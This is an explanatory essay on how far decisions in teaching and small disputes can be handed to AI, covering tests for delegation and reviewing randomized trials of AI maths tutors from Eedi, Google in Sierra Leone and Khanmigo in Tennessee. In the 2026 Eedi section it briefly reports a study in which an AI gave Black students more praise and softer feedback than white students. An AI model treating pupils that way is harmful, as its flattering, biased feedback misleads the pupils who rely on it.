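# Delegating decisions to AI systems in teaching and simple disputes, and where delegation should stop

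## What it means to delegate a decision, and the tests proposed for doing so

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it settle all or part of a question that a person would otherwise settle. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. Traffic lights, for example, took over from police officers at junctions. AI systems have extended it to questions that seem to call for judgement, such as which hint a pupil needs, what grade an essay earns, or who should win a dispute over a small sum. Some such delegation is already routine. Social media algorithms choose the news people read, as the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Human in the Loop!*, and banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage.

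How far delegation should go depends partly on how good the results are and partly on things that a count of good results leaves out. Dignity and belonging are two such things that matter especially in courts and schools. Dignity is a person's standing as someone to whom others owe reasons and respect as well as a correct result. Belonging is a pupil's sense that teachers and classmates know, value and include them.

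### Four degrees of delegation

Deciding a dispute between a tenant and a landlord over £300 of a deposit is low-stakes adjudication, because an error does little harm and someone can correct it later. Software could give the human adjudicator advice, such as a summary of how similar disputes ended, which the adjudicator may follow or ignore. It could draft a decision that takes effect only if the adjudicator approves it. It could issue a decision that binds both sides at once but lets either of them appeal to a human. Or it could issue a final decision with no appeal.

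How much judgment is delegated depends on the decider's discretion, which is the room the rules leave to weigh considerations without a fixed formula. A lease that sets a cleaning charge of £80 leaves the decider almost no discretion, while one that requires a decision on whether damage exceeds "fair wear and tear" leaves a good deal.

Chang reports that some technologists want machines to inform human decisions but never replace them. Chang thinks this limit would fail, because no government could enforce it worldwide and systems that choose for people are already in use. That is a good argument against a general ban, but it doesn't rule out keeping particular decisions with people.

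The four degrees describe who has the right to decide, which can differ from who decides in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An adjudicator who sees only the software's summary of the evidence and its recommended outcome has formal authority but perhaps little real authority. Automation bias, the tendency of people checking a machine to accept its output too readily, widens the gap, and whether sign-off works in practice is an empirical question. Letting software decide, subject to an appeal that a person hears afresh, may well leave more of the decision to people than having a person sign off on a draft, even though it looks like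 the greater degree of delegation.

### Outcome reasons and process reasons

Outcome reasons for or against delegating a decision concern the accuracy, cost, speed and fairness of the results. Process reasons concern who decides and how, and they would hold even if the results were the same. An objection to delegation is a process reason if it would still apply to a machine that reached exactly the decision a good human would have reached in every case.

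Most disputes about delegation mix outcome reasons with process reasons. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) surveys research on bail, child protection, tenancy and credit decisions, and lists the harms found there: copied bias, deeper inequality, invasions of privacy and injuries to dignity. Bias and inequality are matters of outcome, and better software might fix them, but an injury to dignity might remain even then. The same survey notes that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges at bail hearings, which is an outcome reason for delegating. Process reasons can favour machines too, though people mention this less often. For example, a tenant might prefer that no stranger read her bank statements.

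One process reason concerns who answers for a decision. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses Herbert, an imaginary hiring executive who rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he cannot see its reasoning. Kozlovski separates three senses in which Herbert might be responsible: he might be a fair target for blame, he might be able to explain the decision, or the decision might express his own values. On a view Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert is not to blame because he was in no position to know what he was doing. April's rejection is a bad outcome, but there is also a complaint about process. Even if the system had been unbiased and April had been the weaker candidate, Herbert could not have told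 her why she was rejected.

How much weight process reasons deserve depends on one's moral theory. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects that an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists has led much of AI ethics to aim at satisfying as many human preferences as possible. On that approach, a process reason counts only to the extent that people have preferences about the process. But those who argue that a defendant's dignity requires a human judge mean that the defendant has a claim to one, whatever people prefer.

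### The expected-cost test

The simplest outcome test prices mistakes and adds them to the price of deciding:

expected cost per case = cost of deciding + (error rate × cost of an error)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a human adjudicator costs £200 a case and errs in 5% of cases, while a machine costs £5 and errs in 8%. The machine saves £195 a case but makes three more errors in every hundred cases. It is cheaper overall only if an error costs less than £6,500, the point at which 3% of the cost of an error equals the £195 saved.

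Allowing appeals to a human changes both the average cost and the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the machine gets eight in every hundred cases wrong, four of the eight people it wronged appeal, and six others appeal although the machine was right. Ten appeals at £200 each add £20 to the average cost of a case. If the human errs in 5% of appeals, about 4.5 wrong decisions per hundred remain, fewer than the five expected if the human decided every case.

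| Cost of an error | Human decides | Machine decides | Machine decides, with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £205 | £13 | £29.50 |
| £1,000 | £250 | £85 | £70 |
| £6,500 | £525 | £525 | £317.50 |
| £20,000 | £1,200 | £1,605 | £925 |

On these figures, the machine with an appeal costs less than the human, however expensive an error is. This depends heavily on the guess that half of those wronged will appeal. If only one of the eight does, 7.35 errors per hundred remain, and the human becomes cheaper again once an error costs more than about £7,700. So an appeal is worth less where people do not know that they have lost unfairly, or lack the time and confidence to complain.

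The error rates are guesses too, at least at first. If the machine's true rate is 10%, the original break-even point falls from £6,500 to £3,900; if it is 6%, the point rises to £19,500. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) therefore treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty, in which the person delegating must act on beliefs about the system rather than known facts. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, applies the same idea by sorting tasks into tiers of autonomy according to how well defined they are, how easily someone can check the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has done on that type of task. A well-defined, checkable task on which the system has a mature record gets tier 4 if errors are minor but only tier 2 if they are serious. A system new to a task starts as "unproven", however capable it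 is in general, and moves up only on evidence from the lower tiers.

Better estimates would still leave gaps in the sum. It treats every error as separate, whereas a machine's errors may all fall the same way. Two hundred human adjudicators will misread a lease in different ways. One system that misreads a particular clause will decide against every tenant who signed it, and landlords who notice can put the clause into their next contracts. (A uniform error is also easier to correct, once somebody finds it.)

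The calculation also averages error rates across people. Suppose the machine's 8% error rate is 6% for nine-tenths of users and 26% for the remaining tenth, while the human errs 5% of the time for everyone. For that tenth, the machine stops being cheaper once an error costs about £930, not £6,500. Such a gap can arise in hiring. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports an example from a 2025 talk by Chang, in which an algorithm that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff may mark people down simply because they come from a different demographic group.

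The sum also leaves out process reasons entirely. One could try to price them by asking what people would pay for a human hearing, but that price would measure how much people want a hearing, not whether anyone owes them one.

### Reading the evidence

Evidence about outcomes often comes from randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign people or whole classes either to receive something, such as a tutoring program, or to go without it. Because assignment doesn't depend on ability or motivation, the groups should differ at the start only by chance. Researchers can then attribute a later difference to the program if it is too large for chance to explain.

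Researchers often report the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the normal spread of scores. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, found that people selected with the help of a machine-learning system were 0.2 to 0.4 SD more productive. If productivity follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and 0.4 SD to about the 66th. The same gain of five marks is a larger effect in SD among pupils of similar ability than in a mixed class. The meaning of an effect also depends on what the comparison group received. A trial that compares a machine tutor with no tutor shows whether the machine helps, but not whether it can replace a person.

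All such figures depend on somebody being able to tell a good result from a bad one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features that matter for delegation, including how easily someone can verify the output and how much success depends on preference rather than fact. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no comparable check exists for whether an essay deserved a B, so the "error rate" in the expected-cost test has no clear meaning for essay grading.

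### Robbins's test: descriptions, not evaluations

Scott Robbins, who works on the ethics of technology, bases a test on that difficulty. The debate over autonomous weapons produced the idea of meaningful human control, which requires that people keep effective control over what machines do and not just a nominal place in the process. Most proposals for achieving this concern the machine's design or the human's place beside it. In *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), Robbins argues that people must first settle which outputs a machine may produce at all, a step these proposals skip. He would allow machines to describe but not to evaluate.

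*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) sorts the outputs of a hypothetical image classifier into three categories. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive. "Bad" is thinly evaluative, because it gives only a verdict. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thickly evaluative, because they describe and judge in one word. Thick terms worry Robbins most, because a machine that applies them also settles which facts count against a person. He would have the machine report that someone is "solitary" and "loitering" and leave a human to decide whether the person is suspicious. The human can then check the description and is responsible for the judgement. This separation is imperfect, since "loitering" already hints that the person has no good reason to be there.

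The 2025 paper gives four reasons for the rule: nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, machines that evaluate could change human values, and people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot supply. The last reason has become outdated fastest, since language models now write out considerations at length, though it is still unclear whether those considerations produced the verdict.

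In the deposit dispute, the rule would let software establish that the carpet has a burn 4 cm wide that does not appear in the check-in photographs, but not that the burn exceeds fair wear and tear. The rule would also forbid much else, including almost any grading of essays by software. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, suggested a narrower rule that covers only evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as detaining a suspect. That would allow software to grade a practice quiz but not an exam that decides a university place.

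The hiring experiment challenges the claim that nobody can measure a machine's evaluations. Choosing whom to interview is clearly an evaluation, yet its results were measurable. The candidates the system favoured were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Robbins could reply that these figures track productivity and success at interview, and that whether those make someone a good hire is itself an evaluation, which people made when they chose the measures. That seems right, but if people may choose the measure and then check the machine against it, machines can do some evaluative work under supervision. The question is then how good the measure is. There are several decent measures for hiring, but it is hard to think of any for whether a criminal sentence is just.

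### Hard choices

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, proposes another test, based on the structure of the choice and the values at stake in it. Kozlovski rejects two more obvious tests. The stakes cannot settle what to delegate, because people already let machines trade stocks and drive cars. Whether a choice is personal cannot settle it either. If there were a correct answer to which job suits someone best, it would be odd to ignore it merely because the question is personal, and some impersonal questions, such as whether scarce medical resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most, may have no correct answer.

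The underlying theory is Chang's. According to *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017), each option in a hard choice is better in some relevant respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Kozlovski's example is a choice between working as an accountant, which offers security, and working as a musician, which offers artistic pleasure. Even if neither job is better overall, they need not be equally good. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accountancy the better choice, and for many people it would not. An option can therefore be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

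Chang calls the fourth possibility parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but neither is better. In one of Chang's examples, two essays may both deserve a B even though they are not equally good and neither is better. Such a choice can stay hard when the chooser knows everything relevant, so missing information is not the source of the difficulty. The lack of a common unit of measurement is not the source either, although Kozlovski's essay explains hard choices that way. Chang observes that nobody can measure a dessert and a lifetime's achievement in the same units, yet anyone can see which contributes more to a good life.

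When options are on a par, there is no right answer to find, even though a machine would still produce an answer. A person can create a new reason to choose one option by committing to some feature of it. Someone who commits to artistic pleasure, for example, then has most reason to be a musician. Kozlovski infers that people who hand such choices to a machine give up the power to decide who they are.

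Chang's own conclusion is milder. She accepts machines that choose, but wants designers to make them recognise hard choices and call in a human for those. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project to build this into AI design. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she again urges people to stop assuming that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

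*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains why current designs make this difficult. A system that gives each aim a weight and adds up the scores will always find either a winner or a tie, so it cannot register parity. A system that lists every option not beaten on all counts includes too much, because it doesn't separate easy choices between very different goods from hard ones. One of Wang's examples suggests a way around the problem. A formula can rank patients for a donor liver by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. People make the hard choice beforehand, when they decide how large the penalty should be, and software can then apply the formula to each organ that arrives.

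Hard choices are a problematic test for delegation because many of them are trivial. Chang says that even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can be a hard choice. She also says that a person can rationally drift into an option, for example because it is the easiest, instead of committing to it. If drifting is rational, it is unclear what is wrong with letting a machine pick the toaster oven. Wang makes a similar point about choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where an arbitrary pick seems entirely appropriate even though the choice is hard in the technical sense. To explain why choosing a career is different, one has to say that more is at stake, but Kozlovski had set stakes aside.

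The test also suits someone choosing a career better than it suits an adjudicator in a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. The career choice shapes the chooser's own life, but an adjudicator who finds the two cases on a par and then commits to one side shapes other people's lives. The losing side might reasonably prefer a published rule, or even a coin toss.

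## The Eedi trials of a maths tutor checked by humans

A bad hint in a maths lesson usually does little harm, because it wastes only a few minutes and the next hint can usually correct it. But when a pupil answers a question incorrectly, a tutor still has to work out what the error reveals, choose what to say about it, and decide when the pupil has understood well enough to move on. Eedi, a London company with a maths platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools, has run two randomized trials with Google DeepMind to find out how well an AI does this work when a human tutor checks every message.

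### How Eedi narrows the tutor's decisions

Eedi's AI does little diagnosis, because people did most of it when they wrote the questions. Every question has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. According to *Launched*, Eedi's announcement of its second trial, each incorrect answer corresponds to a misconception that Eedi has already named. Suppose the question is "What is 5 + 3 × 2?" and the options are 11, 16, 10 and 30. A pupil who picks 16 probably worked from left to right, one who picks 10 probably added all three numbers, and one who picks 30 probably multiplied them. The AI receives the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, and talks to the pupil only about that. The inference can be wrong, since a pupil may also pick 16 by guessing.

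Eedi calls this tutor "constrained". Craig Barton, a maths teacher who helped build the platform, lists five constraints in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. The tutor starts a conversation only after a wrong answer, and pupils cannot send it screenshots of their homework. It deals only with the misconception in question, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, and ends the conversation when the pupil has understood or stopped making progress.

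Eedi set the constraints in response to trials of AI help without them. In one that Barton describes, at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse in a later closed-book exam than pupils who practised without it. In a chess study he also describes, learners who could ask for hints whenever they liked did worse than learners who received them at regular intervals. The first group knew that asking was hurting their learning but kept asking. If those results carry over to maths lessons, pupils are poor judges of when they need help, and Eedi is right to take that decision away from them.

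That leaves the AI to decide what to say and when to stop. Deciding when to stop is harder to delegate, because it means evaluating whether the pupil now understands well enough to go. Robbins's rule against machine evaluation would exclude that judgement, though it would still allow software to describe what a pupil did, such as adding before multiplying.

### The 2025 trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools in May and June 2025. Some pupils received a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong, while the others entered a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. One of 17 expert tutors read each message LearnLM drafted and approved, edited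 or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

| Share of pupils succeeding | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | AI with human approval | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any correct answer after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The second attempt is a weak test of learning, because the pupil has just discussed that question with a tutor. Performance on the next topic is a better test, and there the AI with human approval led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points. With only 165 pupils, that figure is uncertain. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in the AI's. The researchers put the probability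 that the AI sessions were better at 93.6%. Eedi's headline said that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms human only support", which is more than the interval justifies. Eedi's later description of the findings as "signposts, not conclusions" seems about right.

The design ruled out any longer-term comparison between AI and human tutors because the platform chose between them afresh for every chat. The same pupil might have a human tutor on Monday and the AI on Tuesday, so a test at the end of term would reflect both kinds of help. Researchers can still compare the answers pupils give straight after each chat.

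The trial did not test an AI working alone, because expert tutors approved every message before a pupil received it. *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary of the trial, nevertheless says it suggests that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The best evidence of what the AI would have done unsupervised is the record of what the tutors changed in its messages.

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts untouched. In another 2% they altered only one or two characters, nearly always to change or delete an emoji. When they intervened, the median change was 59 characters, or a few words. The most common reason was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits, or about one draft in nine. LearnLM had been instructed to use Socratic questions to lead pupils to their own mistakes, and it kept asking after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No,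 I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A further 19.5% of edits, or about one draft in twenty, changed the tone or persona.

It is unclear whether all this editing helped. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, suspects that the AI's persistence is also why its pupils did better on the next topic. According to Barton, the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could, while the AI made pupils reflect on where their reasoning had gone wrong. If Groot is right, a tutor who cut the questioning short may have spared the pupil some irritation but also reduced how much the pupil learned. The trial could not settle this because, for understandable safety reasons, no group of pupils received the drafts unedited.

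A high approval rate can also be a sign of automation bias. The tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, so they were evidently reading them. When the LearnLM Team later asked them to review the edited and rewritten messages, they found nothing harmful and only five factual errors. But that review could easily have missed mistakes in messages the tutors had approved unchanged. Tutors also had a reason to work quickly, since 14 of the 17 said the AI's most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once.

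### The 2026 trial

The second trial fixed several of these weaknesses. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a plan for 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools, each of whom would stay in one of four groups for the whole term. After a wrong answer, one group would get Eedi's standard videos and practice questions, and another would chat with a human tutor. The other two would chat with an AI whose messages a human still approved. In one of these, the AI would have only the question, the answer and the misconception, while in the other it would also have a record of the pupil's past performance. The plan set the main outcome as the score on Star Maths, a standardised test that Eedi does not own, so Eedi could not later pick whichever measure looked best.

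Eedi has since published its findings. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) gives the results for 1,179 pupils, who used the platform for one lesson a week between April and July with a teacher in the room. After tutoring of any kind, pupils answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the standard help. Groot said the AI and human tutors were "basically on par".

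Those percentages are lower than the 95% of 2025, but the earlier figure counted a pupil as successful after any correct answer in several attempts, including a retry of the original question. The 74 describes the new result as a shift from the AI's lead in 2025, but that lead was on the next topic, while the 2026 figure covers questions similar to the one the pupil got wrong. On the measure in the first trial closest to the 2026 one, AI and human tutors were also level.

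Star Maths scores did not rise. Among the 916 pupils who took the test both before and after, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with the standard help, and those with a human tutor scored slightly lower. According to The 74, the scores were probably lower because tutored pupils covered less material in more depth. While one pupil talks with a tutor, another is practising something else, and covering more topics helps on a broad test.

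The trial may also have been too short. Ten weekly sessions of 30 to 35 minutes come to less than six hours, and pupils spent only part of that time with a tutor. Barton reports that an earlier two-year trial of the whole Eedi platform, with 3,448 pupils, showed no clear benefit after six months, then a gain of 0.17 SD after a year and about 0.3 SD after two. A further trial found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but only a third of its teachers used Eedi in the classroom. The two-year trial makes slow gains from the platform plausible, but it compared Eedi with whatever other software schools were using, so it doesn't show that conversations with a tutor would add to those gains.

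Chance could also hide a small effect. Brazão calculated that the comparison between the two AI groups, with 375 pupils each, had a 99.2% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD but only a 58.6% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. The human-tutor and standard-help groups were to have 225 pupils each, so comparisons between them are even less sensitive. The loss of pupils adds to the problem, since 916 is only 60% of the 1,525 Eedi announced for the trial. If weaker pupils were more likely to miss the final test in some groups than in others, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

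Pupils tutored by expert humans did no better on Star Maths than those tutored by the AI, so these results weaken the case for delegating the work to either. If videos and practice questions produce the same test scores, a school that cares mainly about those scores has little reason to pay for tutoring conversations.

The extra information about each pupil did little to improve the AI's help. Groot thinks the pupil's history added nothing useful because the AI already knew the misconception behind each wrong answer. Barton had framed this comparison as a test of whether it matters more to know how to teach or to know who you are teaching. But the history covered only learning. Eedi withholds names, ages, gender and ethnicity from the AI, partly because of a Stanford study in which an AI gave Black students more praise and softer feedback on their writing than it gave white students. A trial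 using only a record of quiz answers could hardly test whether pupils work harder for someone who knows them.

The average result also hides a difference between girls and boys. Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than other girls, while The 74 reports that tutoring possibly set boys back. The public part of the registration doesn't list this comparison, and comparing enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. If the difference is real, a school that gave every pupil a tutor because of the average result would help some pupils and set others back. The pattern also appeared with human tutors, so the cause is probably tutoring by text chat rather than the AI.

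### Taking away the check on each message

Human sign-off uses up much of the saving that makes an AI tutor attractive. Groot told The 74 that keeping experts in the loop is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI talks to them directly and humans step in only when a conversation goes wrong. This appears to be the 28-school trial that Goel registered from Harvard in *Bridging the Gap* (2026). In Goel's plan, pupils can also bring in a live human tutor by asking for help.

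Asking for a human works rather like an appeal and has the same weakness, because it depends on the pupil noticing a mistake. A 12-year-old who has just heard a subtly wrong explanation of fractions is unlikely to notice. Such mistakes were rare in 2025, so the bigger risk may be conversations that go on too long, which was the problem human tutors corrected most often. A system that looks for conversations going off track could easily count a bored pupil who is still giving correct answers as a success.

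Goel's trial assigns whole year groups either to Eedi or to their usual teaching and compares their Star Maths scores after a school year. It should show much better than the 2026 trial whether the platform as a whole raises attainment, provided the effect is at least about 0.17 to 0.24 SD. It will not show directly how much checking each message helped, because it has no group in which humans still check every message from the tutor. Goel specifies in advance subgroups for low-income pupils, prior attainment and year group, but not for sex, so the puzzle about boys may remain.

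### Why other studies put human tutors ahead

The government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils in England, but Schools Week reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers and tutors will be. On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a study with a less encouraging result than Eedi's. Teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback, and that the researchers consider the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking". Tutors found five factual errors in the Eedi drafts but changed the pace or tone of nearly 600 messages, a similar combination of sound maths and weak feedback.

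In a separate experiment, Megan Ennion of Cambridge's Faculty of Education measured what a teacher adds. According to *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025), Ennion recruited about 150 students at one sixth-form college and gave them maths questions that were deliberately too hard for them. One group had help from a human teacher, another used a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, and a third used the internet. According to 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the results, the students worked through two 20-minute rounds, the web search had its AI features switched off, and both the teacher and the AI gave prompts instead of answers.

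Students with the teacher solved the most problems and were the least likely to feel stressed afterwards (5.8%, compared with 19.2% with the AI and 32% with web search). The AI group reported more effort in the second round than the teacher's group, which could mean that the AI kept them trying or that the teacher made the work easier. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted harder problems. Ennion thinks teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to them. That is plausible, but the experiment took place in a single college and appears to have relied on one teacher, whose skill may account for some of the gap. Ennion had finished collecting data by August 2025, so the AI was also much weaker than those now available.

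These findings are compatible with Eedi's because both the AI and the human tutors worked under different conditions in the two studies. Eedi's AI had a diagnosis before it started, and an expert could correct its pacing and tone, which Ennion thinks teachers handle better. The human tutors in Eedi's comparison had to work by text chat, often with several pupils at once. Ennion's students attempted problems for which nobody had listed the likely mistakes in advance, and their teacher could give each of them full attention. Eedi also measured success on questions after the help had ended, while Ennion counted problems that students solved with help available.

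However, diagnosis and supervision cannot be the whole explanation. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors who taught one-to-one in live video calls, and found equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. The human tutors were not limited to text chat, and the AI tutors had little special guidance. The GRE students probably had their own reasons to learn. Pupils of 13 in a timetabled lesson often don't, and a tutor has to keep them interested as well as explain the maths.

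The Eedi trials could hardly measure how much a human tutor helps with attendance, because the pupils were in class with a teacher and would have turned up whoever was tutoring them in the chat. Elsewhere, attendance is a large part of the problem. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that most children do not stick with AI tutors long enough to benefit. It cites a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, which says that the intensive tutoring programmes that have proved effective are led by humans and depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged". This is a reason to keep human tutors for the sake of pupils' outcomes, but it depends on pupils' sense of belonging.

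There are only hints so far of how an AI tutor affects belonging itself. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, seven participants praised the personalised feedback from the tutor they thought was human, and seven praised the personalised feedback from the tutor they thought was an AI. But three said the supposed human's feedback was more personal, and nobody said the AI's was. One of Eedi's tutors missed being able to greet a returning pupil by name, because LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. A newer system could easily produce the greeting, but it is less certain that a pupil would feel recognised by it, given that another tutor thought pupils could tell that even the AI's emojis were "a bit fake".

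## AI tutors in ordinary courses in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland

Most schools that adopt an AI tutor will give pupils access during lessons or homework and let the tutor reply directly, whereas Eedi had an expert approve each message before a pupil saw it. Researchers have tested direct access in randomized trials in Sierra Leone, in Tennessee and at the University of Maryland. Maths scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in Sierra Leone and by much less in Tennessee, while course grades fell in Maryland. The trials differed in the tutor, the lessons around it and how much pupils used it.

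### Teacher-led lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and fewer than two-thirds of pupils finish junior secondary school. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that the company ran there with Fab AI, an organisation that promotes technology for the children who learn least. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini app that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. The other classes carried on as usual.

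For eight weeks, the Gemini classes were to use the app in two of their four weekly maths periods, or 12 hours in total. These sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so pupils got no extra teaching time. The teacher introduced the topic and supplied opening prompts written in advance. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes, and the class finished by discussing what it had learned. Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than Google had asked, and 69% of pupils reached the 12-hour target.

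At the end, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher in maths than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. It is wide because the researchers randomly assigned 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual pupils, and pupils in one class share a teacher. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

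The 0.258 SD gain is adjusted for earlier scores, on which the Gemini classes were about 0.17 SD behind the others. Without the adjustment, the gap at the end was 0.216 SD and was not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores is standard and usually makes an estimate more precise, so this is no reason to dismiss the gain, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

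An appendix to the report shows that the whole gain came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, the Gemini classes did 0.08 SD worse than the others. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, too few to conclude that Gemini did harm there, but a ministry planning to use it with younger pupils has no evidence from this trial that it would help them.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the lessons built around it. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, but only the Gemini classes then followed the new routine of prepared questions, work in pairs and class discussion. Google accepts that the package as a whole produced the gain and calls the teachers' part essential. Novelty may have contributed too. Teachers described pupils rushing to class, and it is unclear whether that would last a year.

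Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google estimates that an average pupil gained 0.25 SD, one who started a standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started a standard deviation below gained only about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held some pupils back. But poor readers gained about as much as better ones, which is evidence against the reading explanation, although working in pairs may have helped them because a partner could read the screen. Perhaps a tutor that replies with questions is more useful to a pupil who knows enough to answer them.

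### Converting the gain into years of learning

Announcing the results for Google, Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, achieved in eight weeks. The conversion divides the effect by the amount that pupils normally improve in a year:

years of learning = effect in SD ÷ typical progress per year in SD

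Google took its figure for typical progress from research on low- and middle-income countries. Its results imply that pupils there improve by roughly 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, since 0.258 ÷ 0.21 is about 1.2 and 0.258 ÷ 0.15 is about 1.7. Google also estimated that completing the full 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD, or 1.8 to 2.5 years of typical progress by the same calculation.

A given gain appears to be worth more years of learning where pupils normally learn less in a year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that in Arizona, the research organisation Accelerate equated a difference of 0.11 SD with about three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be worth about seven months. The pupils would have learned the same amount, but they would be compared with pupils who usually learn faster.

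Using the trial's own comparison classes as the baseline would be even more misleading. Their scores rose by 0.007 SD between the two tests, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Dividing 0.258 by 0.007 would give the absurd result that the Gemini classes gained about 37 ordinary terms of learning in one term.

Pupils did not cover more than a year of the syllabus, although "years of learning" also suggests that they did. Half the test questions covered what the classes were studying that term, and the other half covered broader material from grades 7 and 8 and earlier. A head teacher in England or Tennessee should therefore use the 0.258 SD rather than the years. Even that effect may not transfer, because Gemini replaced lessons in which pupils were making little measurable progress.

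### Khanmigo in remedial maths in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor attached to Khan Academy, a widely used website for practising maths. It asks guiding questions and is set up to withhold answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended small remedial groups, which the district scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes.

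In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend the sessions on Khan Academy. The site matched exercises to each pupil's latest test results, and Khanmigo was available in a chat window. The other year groups kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other maths software with no AI tutor. Assemblies, tests and absences used up many sessions, and pupils in the Khan Academy groups averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week.

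The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Nearly all of the measured gain came in the second year, when pupils practised more, although the difference between the years could be due to chance. The combined estimate for both years narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test may also overstate the gain, because Khan Academy used each pupil's earlier results on the same test to choose their exercises. The researchers had registered scores on Tennessee's separate state exam as a joint main outcome, but those scores were not ready when the study was published in August 2026.

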